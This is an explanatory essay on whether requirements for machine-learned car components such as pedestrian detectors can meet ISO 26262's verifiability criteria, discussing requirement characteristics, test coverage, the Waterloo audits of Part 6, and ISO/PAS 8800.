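# Whether AI safety requirements can meet the verifiability criteria ISO 26262 sets for software safety requirements

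## What ISO 26262 asks of a software safety requirement

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets out how carmakers and their suppliers should develop electrical and electronic systems so that a malfunction does not expose people to unreasonable risk. It adapts IEC 61508, an older cross-industry standard, to cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has twelve parts. Part 6 covers software development, and Part 8 covers supporting processes, including how to write and manage safety requirements. ISO reviewed Part 6 in 2024, confirmed it as current and lists it for revision.

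Salay and Czarnecki (2018) note in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that ISO 26262 was developed on the expectation that programmers would write the software, or that tools would generate it from a programmer's model. A camera system that recognises pedestrians is usually a learned component, whose behaviour results from training on example images. Since 2024 a companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, has provided for "AI safety requirements" on such components. The car has to brake for the pedestrian whether its software is programmed or learned, which raises the question of whether a requirement on a learned component can meet the criteria ISO 26262 sets for programmed software, above all verifiability. The answer depends on what the criteria are and how much assurance conventional software actually provides under them.

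### From a hazard to a line of code

Development starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, such as following the car ahead too closely or braking hard on an empty motorway. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still keep control. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards that fall below A are labelled QM, for ordinary quality management.

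For each hazard, the engineers then set a safety goal. According to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), they refine safety goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical safety requirements that refer to particular components, and finally into hardware and software safety requirements. Every requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it comes from.

The ASIL determines how much work developers must do. Tables in ISO 26262 rate methods for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation either way). In the first edition's table of error-handling mechanisms, for example, graceful degradation, in which the system gives up lesser functions to protect the important ones, is rated "++" at ASIL C. At ASIL D, redundant software running in parallel is also rated "++". Developers may substitute a method that the table does not list if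 they explain in writing why it still satisfies the requirement in question.

Westman and Nyberg, in *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262*, found few detailed published examples of such a chain, so they wrote one for the fuel gauge of Scania's trucks, with some values altered to protect the company. The safety goal is that, while the parking brake is off, the gauge shows less fuel than the tank holds or drops below zero. Either error sends the driver to a filling station too early, which is harmless. Near the bottom of the chain, a component that runs every 20 milliseconds must raise an error flag if the voltage from the fuel sensor falls below 200 or rises above 3,000 millivolts. Another must raise a flag if the message with the engine's fuel consumption is more than 0.3 seconds late. When the fuel estimate carries an error flag, the control unit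 sends an error value to the instrument cluster and the needle falls below zero, which satisfies the safety goal.

Traceability means that an engineer can follow that chain in both directions, from the voltage limit up to the misleading gauge or from the gauge down to the C code. Each requirement also holds under stated assumptions, for instance that the float in the tank sits within 10 percent of the true level.

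ISO 26262 organizes development as a V. Engineers refine requirements into a design and then into code on the left arm, then test the code, the assembled software and the system, in that order, on the right. Salay and Czarnecki describe two kinds of assurance in this process: verification, which compares the result of each design phase with the specification from the previous phase, and testing, which is done on the product itself. The process relies on each phase producing a complete specification against which the next can be checked. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that links hazards, goals, requirements and evidence.

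Krammer, Stirgwolt and Martin (2015), in *From Natural Language to Semi-Formal Notation Requirements for Automotive Safety*, complain that ISO 26262 spreads its five levels of requirements over several parts, which makes people more likely to misapply it.

### The characteristics of a single requirement

Under Clause 6 of Part 8, a safety requirement must be unambiguous, comprehensible, atomic, internally consistent, feasible and verifiable, among other characteristics. To see what these rule out, suppose that a car brakes automatically when its radar reports an obstacle, and that its software has this requirement: "withhold the brake request if the radar message is older than 100 ms."

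The sentence is ambiguous. A message's age could be measured from when the radar took its measurement or from when the message arrived, and a reader may not know how to treat a message that is exactly 100 milliseconds old. A better version would be: "In each 20 ms cycle, output no brake request if more than 100 ms have passed since the latest radar message arrived." This version is comprehensible because a tester who has never met the writer can understand it. It is also atomic. If it also included "and switch on the warning lamp", one half could pass while the other failed, and nobody could record a single result. *Requirements on Safety Extensions* (2019), from AUTOSAR, the industry body that standardises automotive software architecture, likewise defines an atomic requirement as one that cannot be split further.

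Feasibility depends on the rest of the car. If the radar sends a message every 50 milliseconds, the limit allows for one lost message. If it sent one every 120 milliseconds, the software would disable the brake function in every gap, and no programmer could fix that. Consistency means that no requirement contradicts itself and that the set as a whole contains no contradictions, as *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) explains. A second requirement to "hold the last brake request while the radar is silent" would contradict the one above. Under ISO 26262, the set should also be complete. Completeness is harder to define, and the same paper observes that it only has meaning relative to something else, such as the preceding hazard analysis.

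Verifiability is the characteristic that matters most for learned components. *UOOR* (2025), a paper on methods for writing requirements, cites the definition from the engineering association IEEE, under which a requirement is verifiable if and only if some process can prove that the system satisfies it. The paper adds that the general standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, offers little guidance on achieving this beyond noting that measurable requirements are easier to verify. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) phrases the criterion as a reviewer's question and adds two practical limits, that the test, inspection or analysis must be finite and that its cost must be reasonable. Finiteness is the important limit here, because a procedure that has to check every possible input can't finish if there are infinitely many.

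*ImReq* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing requirements, sorts the nine characteristics in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 by the information an assessor needs to judge them. An assessor needs information about the project to judge whether a requirement is correct, feasible or necessary, but can judge the other six characteristics, including verifiability, from the wording alone. Judging verifiability this way works for a requirement that compares two clock readings, but less well for "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", which is clearly worded and contains a number even though the wording gives no way to check it.

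A precisely worded requirement can still be wrong, but its errors are easy to find. In Westman and Nyberg's table, the sensor component has to convert the voltage into a fuel level if 200 ≤ voltage ≥ 3000. They presumably meant "between 200 and 3,000". Taken literally, the condition leaves no rule for a reading of 1,500 millivolts, which is in the sensor's normal range. A careful reader or a single test at that voltage would expose the mistake.

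Not every conventional safety requirement is this precise. *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025), which deals with safety systems under IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart IEC 61511, finds many requirements under these standards inherently subjective and relative. For those, it recommends that an assessor study the design documents and make an expert judgment. ISO 26262 descends from IEC 61508, so a comparison with AI safety requirements should not assume that every requirement on programmed software has a numerical limit and a test bench.

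### How developers check the code

Part 6 contains the methods for checking software. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in its first edition (2011) and group them by how they handle faults. Good design and coding practices prevent faults, verification and testing find them, and fault tolerance keeps the remaining ones from causing harm. The 2018 edition groups the checks on a software unit, the smallest piece that developers test separately, under "unit verification."

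Some of these checks do not run the code. In a walk-through, a programmer leads colleagues through the code. In an inspection, reviewers examine it against set criteria. Static analysis tools follow the possible paths of control and data and look for defects, such as reading a variable before it has been set. Formal verification proves mathematically that the code has a stated property.

Other checks run the code. Requirement-based tests compare its output with what the requirement prescribes, and fault injection tests feed it deliberate errors. Testers cannot try every input, so the standard also lists ways to choose which ones to test. Testers can divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test a few from each. They can analyse boundary values, the inputs on either side of a limit, where programmers often make mistakes. They can also guess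 where errors are likely, a method the standard calls error guessing.

Coverage measures then show how much of the code the tests exercised. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) explains that statement coverage measures whether the tests ran each statement at least once, and branch coverage whether they took each branch in every direction. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter because the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Statement coverage carries "++" at ASIL A and B but only "+" at C and D, where developers need the stricter measures anyway. If coverage falls short, developers must add tests or give a rationale.

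### The radar requirement, tested

A programmer might implement the radar requirement like this, with times in milliseconds and a 16-bit counter, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535:

```c
uint16_t age = now - arrival;
request = planned_request;
if (age > 100) {
    request = NONE;
}
```

With a planned brake request present, boundary analysis suggests five tests.

| Age of the message | Expected output | Reason for the test |
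|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | brake request | lowest possible age |
| 99 ms | brake request | just inside the limit |
| 100 ms | brake request | the limit itself, which "more than 100" leaves inside |
| 101 ms | none | just outside the limit |
| 65,535 ms | none | highest value of the counter |

The test at 101 milliseconds runs every statement, so it achieves full statement coverage by itself without checking that a fresh message lets the car brake. Branch coverage also requires a test with a fresh message. Tests at 50 and 150 milliseconds would give full branch coverage but miss the error if a programmer wrote ">=" instead of ">", which only the test at exactly 100 milliseconds reveals. If the condition becomes "older than 100 ms, or checksum wrong", a fresh message and an old one, both with correct checksums, still cover both branches without testing a wrong checksum. MC/DC requires at least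 three tests: a fresh message with a correct checksum, an old message with a correct checksum, and a fresh message with a wrong checksum.

The code above passes all five tests with full branch coverage, but it contains a dangerous fault. The counter wraps to zero after 65,535. If the radar stops sending messages, then 65,586 milliseconds after the last one the software computes an age of 50, treats the message as fresh and allows a brake request based on data more than a minute old. A reviewer who asks what happens when the counter wraps will find the fault, as will a tester who thinks of the same case and feeds in real clock times instead of precomputed ages. A flag that stays set until a new message arrives would fix it.

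After that repair the case is strong, because a reviewer can inspect the code as well as test it. Five tests alone are weak evidence about tens of thousands of possible ages. But the reviewer can see that the code makes one comparison and has two possible outcomes, so a message 5,000 milliseconds old must get the same treatment as one 101 milliseconds old. This inspection justifies extending the results from the few tested values to all the others. A tester could also run all 65,536 values of the counter in a moment, though hardly any other input has so few possible values.

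The requirement also serves a safety goal, which is that the car does not brake hard without cause. The hazard is needless hard braking with another car close behind. In 100 milliseconds a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres, so an old message can show an obstacle where there no longer is one. Withholding a braking request can also be dangerous, since the pedestrian may really be there. The hazard of failing to brake therefore needs separate requirements, such as a warning to the driver that the function is down.

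### Rigour instead of a failure rate

The counter fault is what ISO 26262 calls a systematic fault. Every car with this software has it from the first day, and it appears whenever the same circumstances recur. Random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a flipped memory cell, happen unpredictably, but engineers can estimate how often they occur across many parts. ISO 26262 therefore evaluates hardware quantitatively. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*, the British publication of Part 5, covers metrics for the hardware architecture and an evaluation of how random failures could violate a safety goal. Part 6 covers software requirements, architecture, unit verification and tests of the embedded software, but not a measured failure rate.

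The standard relies instead on an inference that Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle: if developers work with "an adequate level of rigor", the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The ASIL determines what counts as adequate. Nobody measures the remaining risk directly, and the standard does not treat it as zero. It calls for range checks, plausibility checks and external monitors in the architecture, which would be unnecessary if passing every review guaranteed that software had no faults.

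Evidence about how people built and checked conventional software supports a belief about its behaviour but doesn't prove it. Demanding proof of perfection from a learned component therefore goes beyond what ISO 26262 requires of any software. The standard is strict about known errors, though. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a very low but non-zero error rate is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, whereas developers can eliminate every software error on an input they know about. At every ASIL, each failed unit test is serious and someone must assess it.

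### Three questions for every case

The radar example passes on several separate grounds, which are hard to tell apart because it meets them all. A requirement on a learned component can meet some and fail others, so it helps to ask three questions one at a time.

1. Is there a procedure that ends in a pass or a fail?
2. Does passing it support the requirement over the whole input space, meaning all the inputs the component may receive in the conditions it is meant for?
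3. Does the requirement trace to the hazard, so that meeting it makes the harm less likely?

Programmed software can fail any of these conditions. "The gauge shall react promptly" sets no criterion for passing or failing. The radar code with the faulty counter passed a clear test procedure, but the result did not hold for a radar that had been silent for a minute. A rule against recursive functions may be easy to check and hold everywhere in the code, yet contribute nothing to a particular safety goal. In ordinary speech "verifiable" often covers all of these conditions, but the definition of verifiability concerns only the procedure. The other conditions depend on verification against the phase above and on traceability.

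Developers usually check a learned component by measuring its performance on data. They collect examples, such as street scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian, and split them into training data and test data. An algorithm adjusts the component's numerical parameters until its outputs on the training data match the marks well enough. The developers then measure how the component performs on the test data, which played no part in training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often use a third subset to choose between candidate models and their settings.

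Two figures summarise the result: recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real pedestrians. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector makes 980 reports, of which 950 are correct, its recall is 95 percent and its precision about 97 percent. The car drives towards people it has not detected if recall is low, and brakes when no one is there if precision is low. Raising one figure usually lowers the other, since a detector that also reports less certain detections finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms.

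"Recall of at least 95 percent on this test set" is as easy to check as the radar requirement. But a detector could meet it and still miss 50 pedestrians, and in a unit test of programmed software each miss would count as a failure that needs investigating. Whether the figure holds on roads outside the test set belongs to the second question, and a reviewer can't settle it by reading the detector's parameters in the way one can read the comparison with 100.

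### The case for equal criteria

One view is that none of this justifies a lower standard of evidence for learned components. The pedestrian's injuries are the same whether a programmer or a training run produced the fault. ISO 26262 reflects this by having engineers assign the ASIL to the hazard, and the requirements inherit it, before anyone needs to decide how to build the component. If the choice of technique could lower the standard, a company could get a dangerous function approved more easily by training it instead of writing it.

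A test result is evidence that a component meets a requirement only if the component could have failed the test. No test result can show that a detector violates the requirement "The detector shall perform as well as reasonably possible", because the developer can respond to every missed pedestrian by saying that a better result was not reasonably possible. Such a requirement may describe a sound intention, but it adds nothing to a safety case.

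Safety requirements also need to be testable for commercial reasons. Carmakers buy many of their components, and Part 8 requires customer and supplier to comply with the standard jointly and agree on who is responsible for what, including any subcontractors. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development* describes the requirements specification as the basis for agreeing on what the developer will build and for accepting the result. That paper is about software in general, but this matters even more for a pedestrian detector. Without a testable requirement, the supplier cannot show that the work is finished, the carmaker cannot refuse it, and after an accident the two will argue over what the requirement meant.

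Some people who work on autonomous systems also support holding AI safety requirements to the same criteria. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the usual list of characteristics, including unambiguous, verifiable, complete and consistent, to systems that use machine learning, and has suitably qualified people review the requirements against it. Salay and Czarnecki propose considerable changes to Part 6 for learned components, but they leave Part 8's clauses on requirements management and verification unchanged and hold that these apply equally well to the adapted requirements.

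This argument applies to the criteria a requirement has to meet, and much less to the methods for showing that it meets them, because ISO 26262 already lets developers replace a listed method if they can justify the substitute. The argument also doesn't establish that learned components can meet the criteria. If a pedestrian detector can't, a carmaker that applies equal criteria has to limit the detector to a role where less depends on it, or leave it out. Leaving it out may not be safer, because a car without a detector won't brake for pedestrians on its own. ISO 26262 offers little help with that trade-off because it addresses hazards from malfunctions and expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

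## Which ISO 26262 software rules carry over to learned components

Spanfelner and colleagues (2012) examined how well ISO 26262, first published in 2011, suited driver assistance systems. They noted that the left arm of the V assumes a complete specification for every component, and that a function which has to perceive its surroundings may not have one. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, made the problem concrete by asking how to specify pedestrian recognition. The specification would have to include a person in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind a van, but exclude a mannequin in a shop window. People decide such cases easily, but psychological research they cite suggests that rules only partly define a human category like this, and that examples are needed to complete the definition.

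Developers train pedestrian detectors from examples largely because no one can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. "An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" (2017), by three researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, examined which rules in Part 6 of the standard would still work for a learned component. Two of them repeated the exercise in more detail a year later. ISO has since replaced the edition they examined, so their counts are out of date, but the reasons behind those counts still apply.

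### Counting the methods that survive

The first audit found 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to the software unit. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 into techniques that work for a learned component as they stand, techniques that need adapting, and techniques that do not apply. Boundary value analysis and error guessing work as they stand because the tester does not need to know how the component computes its answer. Fault injection also works, since a tester can cut connections in a neural network or randomly change its weights, which are the numerical parameters set during training. A walk-through needs adapting because nobody can talk colleagues through millions of weights. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained network.

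About 40 percent of the techniques fell into the last group, and the share was about the same among the recommended techniques alone. Many highly recommended techniques carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the hazards pose less risk.

Some of that 40 percent reflects how closely Part 6 follows languages like C. The same rules also fit functional and logic programming languages badly, though nobody considers those languages unsuitable for verification. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard state the purpose of a technique instead of its details. For example, the rule on variable names exists to keep reviewers from getting confused and missing a bug, so the standard could require any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. This would be fairer to learned components but also more demanding, because developers would have to find a way to make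 a network clearer instead of dismissing the rule as irrelevant.

The second audit asked which methods remain usable when a component lacks either a specification or a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score for each ASIL:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here *a* is the ASIL and *m* runs over all methods of one type, either verification or testing. *R* is the weight of the recommendation, 2 for "++" and 1 for "+". *C* is 1 if the method still works under the given condition and 0 otherwise. Suppose the standard listed only three verification methods at ASIL D, one highly recommended ("++") and two recommended ("+"), so that their weights add up to 4. If the highly recommended method stops working, the score is 2/4, or 0.50. If one of the others stops working instead, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

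The authors averaged the scores over the four ASILs, which hardly differed from one another.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, half of the review methods and half of the test methods no longer apply, because neither reviewers nor testers know what the component should do. An unreadable implementation rules out three quarters of the review methods, since most of them involve reading the implementation or interpreting an analysis of it. Almost all the test methods still apply, because testers compare outputs with expected outputs and seldom need to look inside the component.

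A typical pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor readable internals. Neither row covers that combination, and the audit gives no score for it. Removing a second condition cannot make more methods usable, so the scores could be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The 0.97 measures only how many test methods a tester can carry out, so it does not show how much the results prove. The five tests of the radar code were good evidence only because a reviewer could also read the code. A tester can likewise divide street scenes into equivalence classes, such as "pedestrian at dusk, partly hidden", and try a few from each. But nobody can inspect the network to confirm that it treats all the scenes in a class alike, so the results are much weaker evidence.

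### Why trained networks lose so many methods

A specification is valuable for safety because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. The threshold "more than 100 ms" defines the correct result for every possible age, while a training set defines it only for the examples it contains. Salay and Czarnecki list ways these examples can mislead. The set may not represent the roads where the car will drive, and it tends to under-represent dangerous situations because they are rare. The component may learn incidental details of the training images, and the world may change after training. Training doesn't serve as verification either, because it fits the component to the same examples that a verifier would have to check it against.

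Salay and colleagues observe that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can still be complete and traceable to a hazard. Lower down, developers can specify what data they need and check whether they got it. The chain of requirements breaks between those levels, where a programmer would have written down how to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

Unreadable internals are a separate problem that only some learned components have. A Bayesian network for forecasting the weather can contain nodes labelled "temperature" and "precipitation type", which a meteorologist can examine. Salay and Czarnecki think a reviewer could find bad logic in a readable pedestrian classifier without any specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Reviewers cannot inspect a neural network's logic in this way. Researchers have built tools that explain a network's individual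 decisions, but some only produce the reasons a person might have given. Those reasons may satisfy a user, but they are not evidence of how the network reached its answer.

This makes even a passed test weaker evidence. If the images with pedestrians in a data set happen to be brighter on average than the others, a network could score well by measuring brightness. The audit proposes two new rules to guard against this. Developers would have to analyse why a test passed or failed, and show that every feature the component uses has a causal connection with its output. Both rules depend on explanations that accurately reflect what the network does.

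Learned components also have an expected error rate, which developers estimate from test data with only a statistical guarantee. Salay and colleagues add that even a perfect estimate describes performance over an unlimited number of inputs, so one car may do worse on one journey. Expecting errors conflicts with the rule in Part 6 that every failed unit test is serious. Salay and Czarnecki keep the rule but also let the safety requirement and its ASIL determine a maximum acceptable error rate, with the surrounding architecture handling the errors that remain. They do not propose a figure for any ASIL, so an assessor cannot decide how many missed pedestrians in a test set are too many.

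The last difference is in how faults are repaired. A programmer who fixes the counter in the radar code changes a line or two, and reviewers can work out what else the change affects. Retraining a network on a few additional images may produce a very different internal structure, and even retraining on the same images can produce a different result. The new version may fail on scenes that the old one handled. The evidence therefore applies only to one trained version, and Salay and colleagues warn that it is difficult to reuse any of it for the next.

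Learned components fail as most software does, by producing a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers can analyse the consequences of such failures much as they always have.

### Partial specifications

Even if nobody can completely specify what counts as a pedestrian, developers can write down some of what they know. Salay and Czarnecki call this a partial specification, a constraint that every input and output of the component must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output.

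| Kind of rule | Pedestrian example | What a violation exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian | A missed pedestrian |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | A false report |
| Invariant | Moving the contents of the image one pixel to the right does not change the answer | An inconsistent answer |

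An invariant requires that a given change to the input leave the output unchanged. If *F* is the detector and *g* is the change, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) must equal *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. For example, *g* might add snow to a street scene or turn summer into winter. Testers like invariants because they can check them without knowing the correct output, by comparing the detector's results on the original and altered images.

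Developers can use partial specifications before the final test. They can generate new training images by adding snow to old ones, choose a network designed to be insensitive to shifts, or penalise violations during training. In the finished car, a monitor can check for outputs that violate a specification.

A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the height rule, because it never reports anyone who is too tall. It also satisfies the invariant, because its output never changes. Only the sufficient condition rules it out. Protection against the hazard of failing to brake therefore depends mostly on sufficient conditions.

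Unfortunately, the sufficient condition is also the hardest rule to check. Written in formal logic, it requires that two legs, two arms, a torso and a head exist and are all connected. A tester who has an array of pixels must first decide whether some of them are a leg, which has no complete definition. The rule therefore defines a concept that nobody can specify using other concepts that have the same problem, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body in a form closer to the image, such as a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to the pixels and a person can still understand. Developers have used such models to detect pedestrians, but they also train them partly from examples.

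Height is easier to check because a car can estimate it from a measured distance and some geometry, without recognising the object. Developers can therefore readily check the rule that guards against false reports, but checking the rule against missed pedestrians needs something very like a second pedestrian detector.

The examples are also less exact than their formulas suggest. In the audit, both conditions hold "with high likelihood", which is an odd qualification for a constraint that all inputs must satisfy. Someone on stilts can exceed the 8-foot limit, which was 9 feet in the previous year's audit. The invariant also cannot hold for every image, because enough one-pixel shifts move the pedestrian out of the picture and enough snow hides the person completely. A usable version needs a limit on these changes, and the formula doesn't indicate what it should be.

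### A rewritten requirement and a decision gate

Requirement 6.4.1 in the first edition of Part 6 obliges developers to write software safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki keep that sentence and add that, for a learned component, the requirements must consist of "the strongest partial behavioural specification" that the developers can define and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. Together, the two specifications must address the possible violation. Requirement 6.4.8 obliges developers to check the software safety requirements against the technical safety requirements and the system design. Salay and Czarnecki add a check that the software safety requirements adequately cover the inputs the component may receive.

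For data coverage, Salay and Czarnecki want variety, but they also want riskier inputs to appear more often, so that the component makes fewer errors where errors do the most harm. They exempt outputs that don't matter for safety. If a detector both draws a box around an object and names it, but the car's safety depends only on the box, only the box needs this treatment.

A reviewer can refute the claim that a rule is the "strongest" by writing down a stronger one that the developers missed, but no review can confirm that none exists. This part of the proposal therefore works better as an instruction to developers than as a criterion for an assessor.

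Before any of this applies, a safety requirement has to pass what the audit calls a decision gate. Developers must assess whether the requirement needs a learned component, and they must use programmed software if that would be acceptable. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" would pass the gate because nobody can specify it completely, but "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" would not, because engineers could build it from lidar or radar with ordinary signal processing. If one component has both kinds of requirement, developers should consider splitting it in two.

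Developers can sometimes also replace a requirement with a stricter one they can specify. A car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians, so it may not need to identify which obstacles are pedestrians. But Salay and Czarnecki note that if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it does need to know which one is a person.

The example also suits a car park better than a city street, because at 50 km/h a car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds. To brake in time at higher speeds, the car has to judge early whether something at the kerb is about to move into its path, and that depends on whether it is a person or a litter bin. The stricter requirement could also make the car brake hard for every drifting plastic bag, which may cause the rear-end collision that the radar requirement was meant to prevent. "Obstacle" is therefore harder to specify completely than it looks, since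 somebody has to decide whether a plastic bag counts as one.

The gate is still a reasonable rule, because it limits the difficult part of the argument to functions that need it. It gives some support for confining learned components to narrow roles, but Salay and colleagues at Waterloo did not want to ban these components from perception. They recommend that the standard set different requirements depending on whether a function is specifiable, "rather than disqualifying this class of functionality". They do advise against end-to-end driving, in which a single network maps camera images directly to steering commands.

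### How ISO/PAS 8800 took up the problem

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Carmakers are meant to use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in heavy fog has what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm. ISO 26262 leaves out such shortfalls, which ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover.

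Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive AI safety requirements, the requirements on a car's AI system that keep its errors from creating unreasonable risk of physical harm. Mickle and Nelson list the clause's objectives in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for requirements engineers. Developers should specify a complete and consistent set of requirements that is sufficient for AI safety, refine the set as they learn from development and testing, and state the limits of the system over its input space. They should also trace each requirement to a source, such as a scenario or a cause that the safety analysis found, and justify the requirement with evidence of how it addresses that source.

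This is recognisably the language of ISO 26262, but refinement works differently. In the fuel gauge example, engineers worked down from the gauge to a voltage limit. For a learned component, Mickle and Nelson explain, developers may be unable to compute the probability of an error because the input space is too complex. They show how to refine a requirement in that case, using the example of a network that should miss a nearby pedestrian twice in succession less than once in a million hours. The refined version requires that no such double miss occurs in a set number of hours of driving, and that the developers demonstrate "sufficient diversity" among the pedestrians. A tester can check the first part by counting double misses, but the second has no pass criterion until somebody lists the types of pedestrian and how many of each are enough.

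The criteria in ISO 26262 Part 8, Clause 6, which include verifiability, apply to dataset requirements. According to Mickle and Nelson, Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 makes developers ensure that requirements on data follow these criteria and trace to the AI safety requirements. Their account of Clause 9 mentions completeness, consistency, traceability and justification but no such reference to Clause 6, though Clause 9 may still contain one. Many AI safety requirements fall under the criteria anyway, because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the AI parts of a car are also subject to ISO 26262, and a requirement derived from that standard's technical safety concept remains a safety requirement in its sense. It is less clear whether the criteria apply to requirements that developers derive from ISO 21448 or from general properties of AI systems such as robustness.

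Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers verification and validation, from tests of the AI component to tests of the integrated system, including the choice between virtual and physical testing. The standard defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled, as quoted in Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on datasets. Verification under this clause, too, is possible only if each requirement has a criterion for passing or failing.

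Annex C, a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, is an official successor to the Waterloo audits. The August 2024 draft divides it into one section on Part 4 of ISO 26262, which covers the system level, and another on Part 6. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but is not binding.

ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many applications and develops too fast, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, or safety case. According to ISO's summary, it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

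The introduction and the clauses are compatible, but together they leave developers with more to justify. Developers following ISO 26262 can point to a table that lists what to do at ASIL D, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to state requirements clearly, trace them, supply evidence and argue that the evidence they chose is enough. The criteria for a well-written requirement have carried over much better than the tables of methods.

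ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient on its own for some AI technology, which it equates with Class I in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI in safety functions in any industry. That report classifies AI technology partly by how well existing safety standards transfer to it. A network that processes street scenes is unlikely to belong to Class I, given what the Waterloo audits found.

### Nine requirements for one detector

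*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a derivation under Clause 9 can produce. The example, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A detector determines whether the car is inside the function's operational design domain (ODD), the roads and conditions in which the function is meant to work. If the detector mistakes an ordinary road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, the driver may accept an offer of hands-off driving where the system can't steer safely.

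The ISO 26262 hazard analysis rated this hazard QM, so no ASIL applied. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because it could injure people and was not trivially controllable. An AI safety requirement may therefore have no ASIL to inherit.

The paper derives nine requirements with numbers in them from one sentence, that the system "shall use diverse sensing procedures" to keep the car within its ODD. Six of the nine concern matters such as how often the system combines its sensor data, how it reacts to poor calibration and how old its maps may be. One of these six requires the detector to compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and the system to request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80. Engineers can test that reaction much as they tested the radar code, but whether a score of 0.80 means anything depends on the learned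 component.

The remaining three concern what the detector has learned, and they are weaker. One allows accuracy to fall by at most 1 percent under "moderate camera noise" and "light-moderate weather conditions", but two testers could easily disagree about what is moderate. Another allows accuracy to differ by at most 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads. Testers can at least calculate that difference once they have agreed on the data.

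The third requirement sets a minimum of 99 percent correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. If each of the five outputs per second counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors while the second would allow one. Perhaps Abbaspour and colleagues count uninterrupted episodes instead, but the requirement does not specify what to count, so a supplier and a carmaker could disagree about whether the same drive passed. They offer the list only as a proof of concept, but ambiguity and combining two limits in one requirement are ordinary flaws. A careful reviewer could find and correct them in a requirement for a neural network, just as a careful reader could correct the fuel gauge's voltage range.

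A reviewer can't judge from the wording of the requirements whether meeting the numbers makes the car safe enough. To assess that, the paper proposes a loop in which engineers measure performance in many test scenarios, estimate the remaining risk, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

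### Dataset requirements against the same criteria

Clause 11 explicitly adopts the Clause 6 criteria, so data requirements should have the strongest case for being treated like software requirements. In their 2025 paper, Abbaspour and colleagues apply the criteria to three examples, using the techniques that Part 6 lists for testing code.

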